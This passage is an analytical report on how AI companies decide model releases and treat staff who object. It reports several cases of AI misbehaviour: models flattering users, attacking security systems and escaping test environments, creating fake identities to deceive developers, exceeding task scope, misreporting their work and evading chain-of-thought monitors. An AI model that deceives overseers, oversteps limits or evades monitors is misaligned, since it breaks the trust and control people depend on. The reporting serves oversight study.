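Many safety disputes would never reach the Safety Advisory Group under these rules. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. But the GPT-4o update that flattered users did not raise any of the three tracked risks, so the framework did not address whether the testers' misgivings should have stopped it. The 2025 version also moved persuasion, one of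 the draft's four risk areas, to other company policies.

The framework only partly covers the hypothetical model that misreports its own actions in 2% of test runs. OpenAI studies the category that includes deception but sets no release threshold for it. If the model has also reached High capability in an area such as cybersecurity, the Safeguards Report has to show that the protections work despite the deception. Otherwise, the framework does not settle who decides.

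OpenAI's policy also allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Two companies that both followed this last condition could not keep undercutting each other. The executives who want to release the model would still decide whether OpenAI has met the conditions.

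### The framework written for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It adds little about who decides and refers the reader to the appendix of the 2025 framework. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older document "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

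The new document bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk is too high until further protections bring the risk down. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it must write a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Later readers can then check whether any of those conditions has come about. But the document states that a model within acceptable limits "may be approved" and does not name the person who approves it.

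The document also states that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on those who argue that a model is less dangerous, but the document presents it as an example of caution, not a fixed rule.

OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks for EU purposes, is responsible for complying with the EU code. Seven kinds of officeholder can propose changes to the policy, including the Safety Advisory Group and the general counsel. OpenAI presents important changes to the Irish board and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. This deadline applies to policy changes, so it doesn't speed up disputes about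 releases.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. At the end of that month, it was still "working on a framework to codify" its new practices for training. OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December.

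The announced changes mostly concern training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes stricter isolation of research systems, wider monitoring and stronger evidence of good behaviour at every stage of training, and promises to bring these together in the framework. The document proposes no change to who recommends, who decides or who can reverse a decision.

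The delay matters because the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in advance, so it had to write it with a particular model already waiting. The argument for setting a standard before anyone has a launch to defend applies here too, although the standard may still be good, and engineers who have studied a real model may know better what to ask for. A rule that changes apply only to later models would not have helped, because there was no earlier standard to fall back on.

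OpenAI's staff must pause an activity if they cannot conclusively clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. This is the only one of OpenAI's published rules covered here that sets both a deadline and a default outcome. The alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they disagree about whether it is false, they have not conclusively cleared it, so staff must pause the activity. The rule covers model activity already under way, and OpenAI has no equivalent for a release.

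### Anthropic's two signatures

Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, together decided whether the model had reached a threshold and whether to release it. If they chose to release it, they first had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

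If both people had to agree, each had a veto, which suits decisions where a bad release is far worse than a delay. Version 2 had no tie-break, so a reader could assume that a disagreement would stop the release. But the chief executive might have prevailed instead, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy would predict when the other person is a subordinate.

The benefit also depends on how much the two people's judgements differ. In 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the officer's post. He had the expertise to understand the evidence and the standing to resist the chief executive. But he was also helping to build the models, so he was not an independent safety authority.

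The policy gave the officer other powers that OpenAI's advisers lack. The officer approved training decisions as well as releases, received anonymous reports that the company was breaking its own policy, and had to notify the board of serious cases. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. Under earlier versions, an executive who wanted to go ahead without the required protections had to break the rule or get the board to change it. Without a binding rule, more of the decision rests on the judgement of whoever is in charge, so it matters more who that is. Version 3.2 later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review. Outside reviewers can improve the evidence and make it harder to ignore, but the Trust's powers over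 their work are weaker than the power to decide whether a model is released.

### Other companies

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and the Emirati company G42 all published frameworks in early 2025 that identified someone to review or approve releases.

| Company | Who prepares the case | Who approves or oversees, in the early 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff write a safety case for models that reach a critical capability | An "appropriate" corporate governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council |
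| Microsoft | Staff assess the model and recommend whether to deploy it | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team, which can approve, ask for more tests or require more protections |
| G42 | Staff assess risks and safety measures | A Frontier AI Governance Board that includes the general counsel and the head of technology risk |

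Microsoft's and Meta's arrangements resemble OpenAI's, in that managers decide based on advice. An outsider cannot tell from Google DeepMind's wording which council would handle a given model, or whether its members come mostly from safety or product. G42 lists the offices represented on its board, most of which deal with risk or law. That probably makes the board more cautious than product executives would be, but the list gives little indication of who wins if the chief executive disagrees with the board.

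xAI's framework of August 2025 assigned particular risks to "risk owners". An owner can make sure that somebody is working on a danger, but owning a risk is different from having the right to stop a release.

### What the law adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is adequate. Companies must give the people in these roles enough resources, let staff challenge decisions about these risks, and give the staff who assess the risks enough independence to do so without bias. Meta declined to sign the code.

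California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their internal governance and how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Breaking the framework can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which makes written promises more credible but also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague. A company would be much safer promising "appropriate" consideration of safety objections than promising to answer every one within five days, because it could then be fined for taking six.

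Neither text gives safety staff a veto or names the person who must decide. SB 53 does require large developers to let certain employees report serious dangers or violations anonymously, and to give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. This goes further than OpenAI's promise to track and investigate reports. But the requirement covers only serious dangers and breaches of the law, so an employee who thinks a 2% failure rate is too high may not qualify.

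Companies can follow all of these rules and still behave very differently. Leaders at one company might reject their advisers' recommendations every month, while leaders at another company with the same written policy never do. OpenAI's framework does not require the company to publish how often this happens.

Outsiders can find it hard to establish even basic facts about who does the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the month before. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether a team that can assess those risks together still exists. The text of the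 2025 framework would be the same either way.

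## Release disputes at AI companies: who objected, who decided and what followed

A few disputes on record give some idea of how people have used these powers. Nearly all the public evidence comes from leaks and company statements, and both are selective. Employees have more reason to leak a dispute they lost than one they won, and companies like to announce decisions that make them look careful. If a safety researcher finds a problem and the product manager quickly agrees to fix it, nobody outside the company hears about it. The known cases can therefore show where an objection got lost, or what evidence people had when they decided to wait, but not how often objections succeed.

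### Google's Bard

In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products for risks recommended against launching the chatbot Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, the New York Times reported the following month. According to Bloomberg, other employees who tried Bard found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. In February, one employee had called it "worse than useless" in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

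This evidence was mostly bad answers that testers had collected. It showed that Bard could give dangerous advice, but not how often it would or how many users would follow it. Google was also in a hurry because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February.

The reviewers reported to Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group. The Times' sources said she removed their recommendation from the risk review and played down the dangers. Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document. She also told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had sent the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental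 launch with guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

Gennai disputed that she had played down the risks. But her explanation is consistent with the claim that she removed the recommendation, and it gives a reason for doing so. She said the reviewers could list risks but had no say on the launch, which would make this a dispute over authority.

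As a manager, Gennai was entitled to disagree with her reviewers, but the senior leaders may have approved the launch without knowing that the two people who had examined Bard's risks most closely opposed it. They might have approved it anyway, and a limited launch with warnings was defensible. Gennai could have avoided the problem by sending them the original review with her corrections.

### The Deployment Safety Board

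OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. The disputes on record are about people bypassing the board.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the safety board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests to the New York Times in June 2024, relying partly on what colleagues had told him. He said the board learned of them through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later corrected itself and confirmed his main point, saying that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

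Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot more widely in February 2023. Within two weeks it had to limit conversation length because the chatbot had insulted and threatened some users in long exchanges. A proper review of the earlier tests in India might have caught this behavior.

OpenAI's directors knew little about the Indian tests. The journalist Keach Hagey wrote in her 2025 biography of Sam Altman that an independent director heard about them from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned them. That winter, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. She could check the claim only because the safety board kept records of its approvals.

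The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster model that OpenAI announced in November 2023, was about whether it needed review. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said it did not. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. In 2026, in a recorded deposition played at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Murati testified that Altman's statement to her was untrue. Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous leak, but this is still one executive's memory of a conversation with another.

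OpenAI's fullest public response to complaints about Altman from this period is the outcome of a law firm's review in March 2024. The firm found that the directors who briefly dismissed him in November 2023 did so because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety. The findings don't establish what the lawyer said about GPT-4 Turbo.

Microsoft started its test without asking the safety board, and Altman allegedly relayed a legal opinion that the board's approval was unnecessary, so nobody had to override the board. A veto does little if the people who want a release can also decide that the veto doesn't apply. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this by having the Safety Advisory Group decide whether the framework covers a model.

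### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and began withdrawing it within days. The company has not named the person who overrode the testers' misgivings about the update.

According to OpenAI, the testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no launch test measured it. In November 2025, the New York Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had given a more specific warning, that the update was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. The trial had also shown that users were more likely to return to this version daily. If the Times is right, OpenAI had been told roughly what was wrong but gave more weight to the usage figures. By OpenAI's account, it had only a vague feeling to go on, which would have been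 much harder to act on.

OpenAI announced several changes to its launch rules a week after the release:

- Staff must explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even if staff can measure them only indirectly or by judgement and the user trial looks good.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight, and some users can volunteer to try a model early.
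- New tests measure flattery.
- The company announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

The second rule would have made the most difference in this case, because it lets testers' unease count against good user data. But it sets out grounds for blocking a launch without specifying who can block it. If the same managers still weigh the two, they could make the same choice again without breaking the rule.

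### The shelved "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI told its council of advisers on wellbeing that it was pressing ahead with an erotic version of ChatGPT. The advisers were "unanimous—and furious", according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*. Some employees and investors worried about risks to minors and about users becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. After a delay and an internal debate over whether to scrap the plan, the company halted it indefinitely.

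The reason OpenAI gave was that hard data was lacking and it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. But the same data had been lacking in January, so something else must have changed the company's mind. It may have been the advisers' arguments or the investors' concerns, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

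### The August 2026 training pause

OpenAI presented its decision to slow down its Astra model as its own response to test results and the recent Hugging Face incident. Nobody has publicly identified an objector.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. A model has this capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on experts' assessments and a few days of preliminary tests.

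OpenAI in fact stopped several kinds of work, for different reasons and lengths of time.

| What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Gradually, after staff checked each kind of work |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The incident, and a need for better isolation and monitoring | After two weeks |
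| Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | The assessment of 7 August | As staff moved the work to more secure systems, with much of it still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | A need for stronger evidence of alignment and a more secure training environment | 28 August |

In its statements, OpenAI does not say who ordered any of this or confirm that the decision went through the Safety Advisory Group and leadership as the framework prescribes. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

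Later tests supported the caution about Astra's capability. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of an operating system. If OpenAI had waited to add protections until it gave Astra a final rating of Critical, its highest danger level, on 1 September, it would have spent several weeks developing the model under weaker controls.

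OpenAI then justified releasing Astra partly by citing tests of its behaviour. Researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and released it in September.

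Britain's AI Security Institute got more worrying results later that month. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, noted that it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's results and the institute's could both be accurate, because their tests put the model in different situations, and a model can pass a test that its developer built after the last accident and still misbehave elsewhere.

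People also disagreed about whether the pause had come in time. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks. Staff had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests, and Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. Still, the break-in probably made the pause easier to order, since nobody could dismiss the danger as hypothetical. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a worrying test result alone.

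### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its test results, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The company's researchers had raised concerns about the model, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, published in Japan Today.

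*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the concerns rested on two safety evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. The press reports do not name the tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to users. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission and did not always describe its actions accurately. It had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which is useful in an agent but can be a problem when the agent meets a restriction.

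Jain, speaking for the company, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". None of these reports establishes who made the decision. Jain may have had the authority to stop the release, or she may have advised Altman or another executive who agreed with her. Product managers may even have agreed as soon as they saw the results. These possibilities would look the same from outside, so the case can't show whether safety staff at OpenAI have a veto in practice.

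The outcome fits the launch rules OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, which made deception a reason to block a launch. But GPT-6.1 was an easier case in one respect, because the researchers in 2026 had two test results that were worse than those of the model already on sale, while the GPT-4o testers had a feeling that something was off. It remains unknown whether OpenAI would drop a major release because of its testers' unease alone.

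The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) and other reports said the company had scrapped the release. Both descriptions are partly true, because OpenAI dropped this version but, according to Jackson, planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the September release, on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests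 the model would refuse after finding that it had become easier to jailbreak. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) that the launch also came with stricter cybersecurity safeguards that could interfere with some legitimate security research.

These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1, the version OpenAI had dropped. They do suggest that OpenAI's standard for release was not simply "no worse than the last model", because GPT-6.2 was still worse than GPT-6 on one measure of honest reporting. GPT-6.1 had failed partly because of how it reported its work. Perhaps the fault had become small enough to accept, or OpenAI thought its monitoring would deal with it. Either could be a good reason, but an outsider would need the results for all three models on the same tests, and the limit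 OpenAI applied, to tell whether GPT-6.2 had met the standard or OpenAI had lowered it.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reassuring results too. He argued that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so a more capable model with similar scores is actually doing worse. His warning about how to read the scores seems right, although we can't tell from it how much worse the model is. He also gave OpenAI credit for reporting the unfavourable results plainly.

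### Whether a company should make the decision

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to drop GPT-6.1 but should not have been the one to decide. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and it had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Any company also has a financial reason to release its best model. Some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic, and a competitor could ignore the same warning signs to catch up. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

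He also considered the suspicion that the cancellation was a publicity stunt to make the technology look powerful. He answered that many people in the field sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had been reacting badly to safety news. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new model.

A reader commented on the article that OpenAI had created the model, so only OpenAI could decide not to release it. A stronger version of this argument is that the company knows the model best. Its staff watched the model throughout training and can run tests that nobody else can. They found the faults in GPT-6.1 before any outsider reported them. A government office that saw only the finished model and a summary of the results might have approved its release.

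A company's knowledge of its own model is a good reason to make it do much of the testing, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone. The company can share its evidence with others, and outsiders sometimes find things it missed, as the AI Security Institute did with Astra. Knowing the model best also doesn't give a company a reason to consider harm to people who aren't its customers.

The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Under Jackson's proposal, a company could still refuse to release its own model, since government approval would permit a release without requiring one. The outside body would matter only when the company wanted to go ahead. It would have made no difference to GPT-6.1, but it could have asked OpenAI to explain why GPT-6.2 was good enough. The proposal would also slow releases and hold up some safe models for no benefit.

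### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026, Axios described a split between researchers and management that was partly about the newest internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic, which some researchers doubted anyone could use safely. Staff accused management of putting the race with competitors ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary, *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). Some experts were convinced that people could keep control of much more capable systems, while others wanted to pause training new models.

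Their main evidence was that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, a point that Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had made publicly in September. The same month, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that there was a nonzero chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade. A nonzero chance could be negligible or alarmingly high, so his statement is less informative about any particular model than Selsam's. The Axios article drew on enough interviews to show that the disagreement went beyond one or two unhappy employees. The interviews can't show what share of staff held these views, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter.

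Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had partly agreed with the worried staff. After Hubinger's statement, he published an essay calling for the industry to slow down so researchers could develop better safeguards. After Anthropic's stock market debut, he said that fast development and safety do not necessarily conflict. He promised that the company would not speed up training or releases until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control, whatever the commercial or political pressure.

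OpenAI's position is less well documented. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, the leaders of both companies, including Altman, argue in general terms that advanced AI will bring medical breakthroughs and faster scientific progress, and that China could overtake the United States if American companies held back. This is a case for building such models, but it doesn't address the staff's point about tests. OpenAI had come closer to addressing it in September, when it paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted by Japan Today.

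Both companies kept developing more powerful models. Restricting public access, as both have done with some models, does little to address these concerns, because the companies were already using the models in question internally. Both promises also depend on when the company feels confident, and the executives the staff were criticising would judge that.

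## What happened to AI company staff who objected

An employee who thinks a release is unsafe has to consider what will happen to them if they say so. Outsiders can't tell how often employees who object lose their jobs, because those who keep them rarely make the news. Most well-documented cases come from OpenAI, and in several of them the company and the employee disagree about why the employee left.

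### OpenAI in 2024

In 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

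Leike left by choice after losing a long argument about priorities, so his case isn't evidence that OpenAI punished objectors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned a month earlier, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. By his count, nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on those risks had left. He suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was unprepared for the technology it was building, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

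OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company had told him that a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he sent to the board criticising OpenAI's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

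In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise itself, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back any vested equity. Within days, the company dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

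The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

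Companies have the best grounds for resisting that last request, because it would let a single employee decide when the other processes had failed. An anonymous route to a regulator would meet much of the same need without making trade secrets public. But it would help only if the regulator had the expertise to judge the complaint and the power to act on it.

Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, the Press Herald (2024) reported. Five senators then wrote to Altman, according to Whistleblower Network News. They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers, according to the copy of the letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz.

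### The October 2026 dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI reportedly began investigating a suspected leak after a September article about the design of its Astra model, which was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

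The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reportedly found that they had used disappearing messages in their chats with him. Plenty of people use that setting for ordinary privacy, though it may look suspicious here. The setting also makes it harder for either side to prove what the messages contained.

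OpenAI said publicly that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers denied leaking the Astra story or sharing confidential information outside the company. They also described three different reasons for their dismissals, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and other reports.

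| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for dismissal, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the evaluation group OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring | "Speaking too much" to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
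| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake |

The company's account and Korbak's could both be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to METR can still tell METR more than the rules allow. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak and the security team may have had different ideas of what he could share. Wang's case seems to have less to do with outside evaluators. If her account is right, OpenAI dismissed her over access she had already asked its IT staff to remove.

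OpenAI told reporters that it had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. It did not directly answer questions about which policies the researchers had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It also has not disclosed what information they allegedly mishandled. Without those facts, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. The researchers' claim that OpenAI fired them for putting safety first would be much more believable if it turned out that product staff who broke the same rules had kept their jobs.

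The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October to three OpenAI oversight groups: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to bring outside safety auditors into the company, as it had promised, to keep its models open to monitoring, and to let safety staff talk freely with outside experts. An internal OpenAI memo agreed with these recommendations and praised the three researchers' work.

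The letter's most important claim for release decisions is that the researchers' former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". This is the researchers' impression of other people's feelings, and nobody has published a survey that could test it. It is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and may decide to talk to METR less. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing the rules they broke, without repeating the sensitive information. It may have legal or privacy reasons not to discuss individual employees, but it could still explain the rules to everyone else.

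Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the representatives also wrote in their letter that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

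On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. Better monitoring might therefore have prevented the break-in, although a replay is an easier test than a live incident because the developers already know what went wrong. The two employees appear to have been right about an important weakness, but their warning didn't change the schedule.

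### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister led the OpenAI team that wrote the rules for using its products. She opposed the planned erotic version of ChatGPT, which the company later shelved. She worried that it could harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation material and teenage access were too weak. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reported it in February.

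OpenAI's stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to the American radio station KFGO. The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

OpenAI later decided to halt the product, which makes her objection look sensible but doesn't show why she lost her job. An executive can be right about a product and also have mistreated a colleague. An outsider would need the colleague's complaint and the findings of any investigation to decide between the two accounts, and neither is public. The timing still gave other employees reason to worry, because a senior person had opposed a launch the company wanted and lost her job before the company decided to halt the product.

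Another OpenAI researcher resigned that February over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that the ads had "a potential for manipulating users". Like Leike, she left by choice and could explain her objection publicly.

### Reorganised safety teams

A company can weaken an objection without dismissing anyone by splitting up the team that would make it. The disputed reorganisation of OpenAI's Preparedness team in summer 2026 may be an example. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI denies this, but the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Nobody appears to have lost a job, according to Constantin.

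Spreading the work across existing teams may help, because a cybersecurity expert who works alongside the engineers building a model will probably find problems sooner than one in a separate department. But a release can carry several moderate risks that, combined, justify a delay, so someone has to consider them together. The Safety Advisory Group could do this if it receives all the results.

OpenAI had broken up its mission alignment team earlier in 2026. It moved the seven members to other teams and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team promoted the company's stated mission and was not responsible for approving models, so its loss probably affected releases less.

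In 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern at technology companies. Executives support an idealistic team at first, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and eventually dissolve it while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The Superalignment team fits this description fairly well. However, fast-growing companies also reorganise product teams often, and nobody has compared how long the two kinds of team last.

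### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Public cases at Anthropic have mostly involved resignations. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon resigned that September. Resignations can draw attention to a concern, but they are weak evidence of how a company treats people who object and stay. Evan Hubinger's public warning about the dangers of AI gives a more favourable impression, since Anthropic's chief executive followed it with an essay that partly agreed. But Hubinger was writing about the technology in general, and employers can tolerate that more easily than criticism of an upcoming launch.

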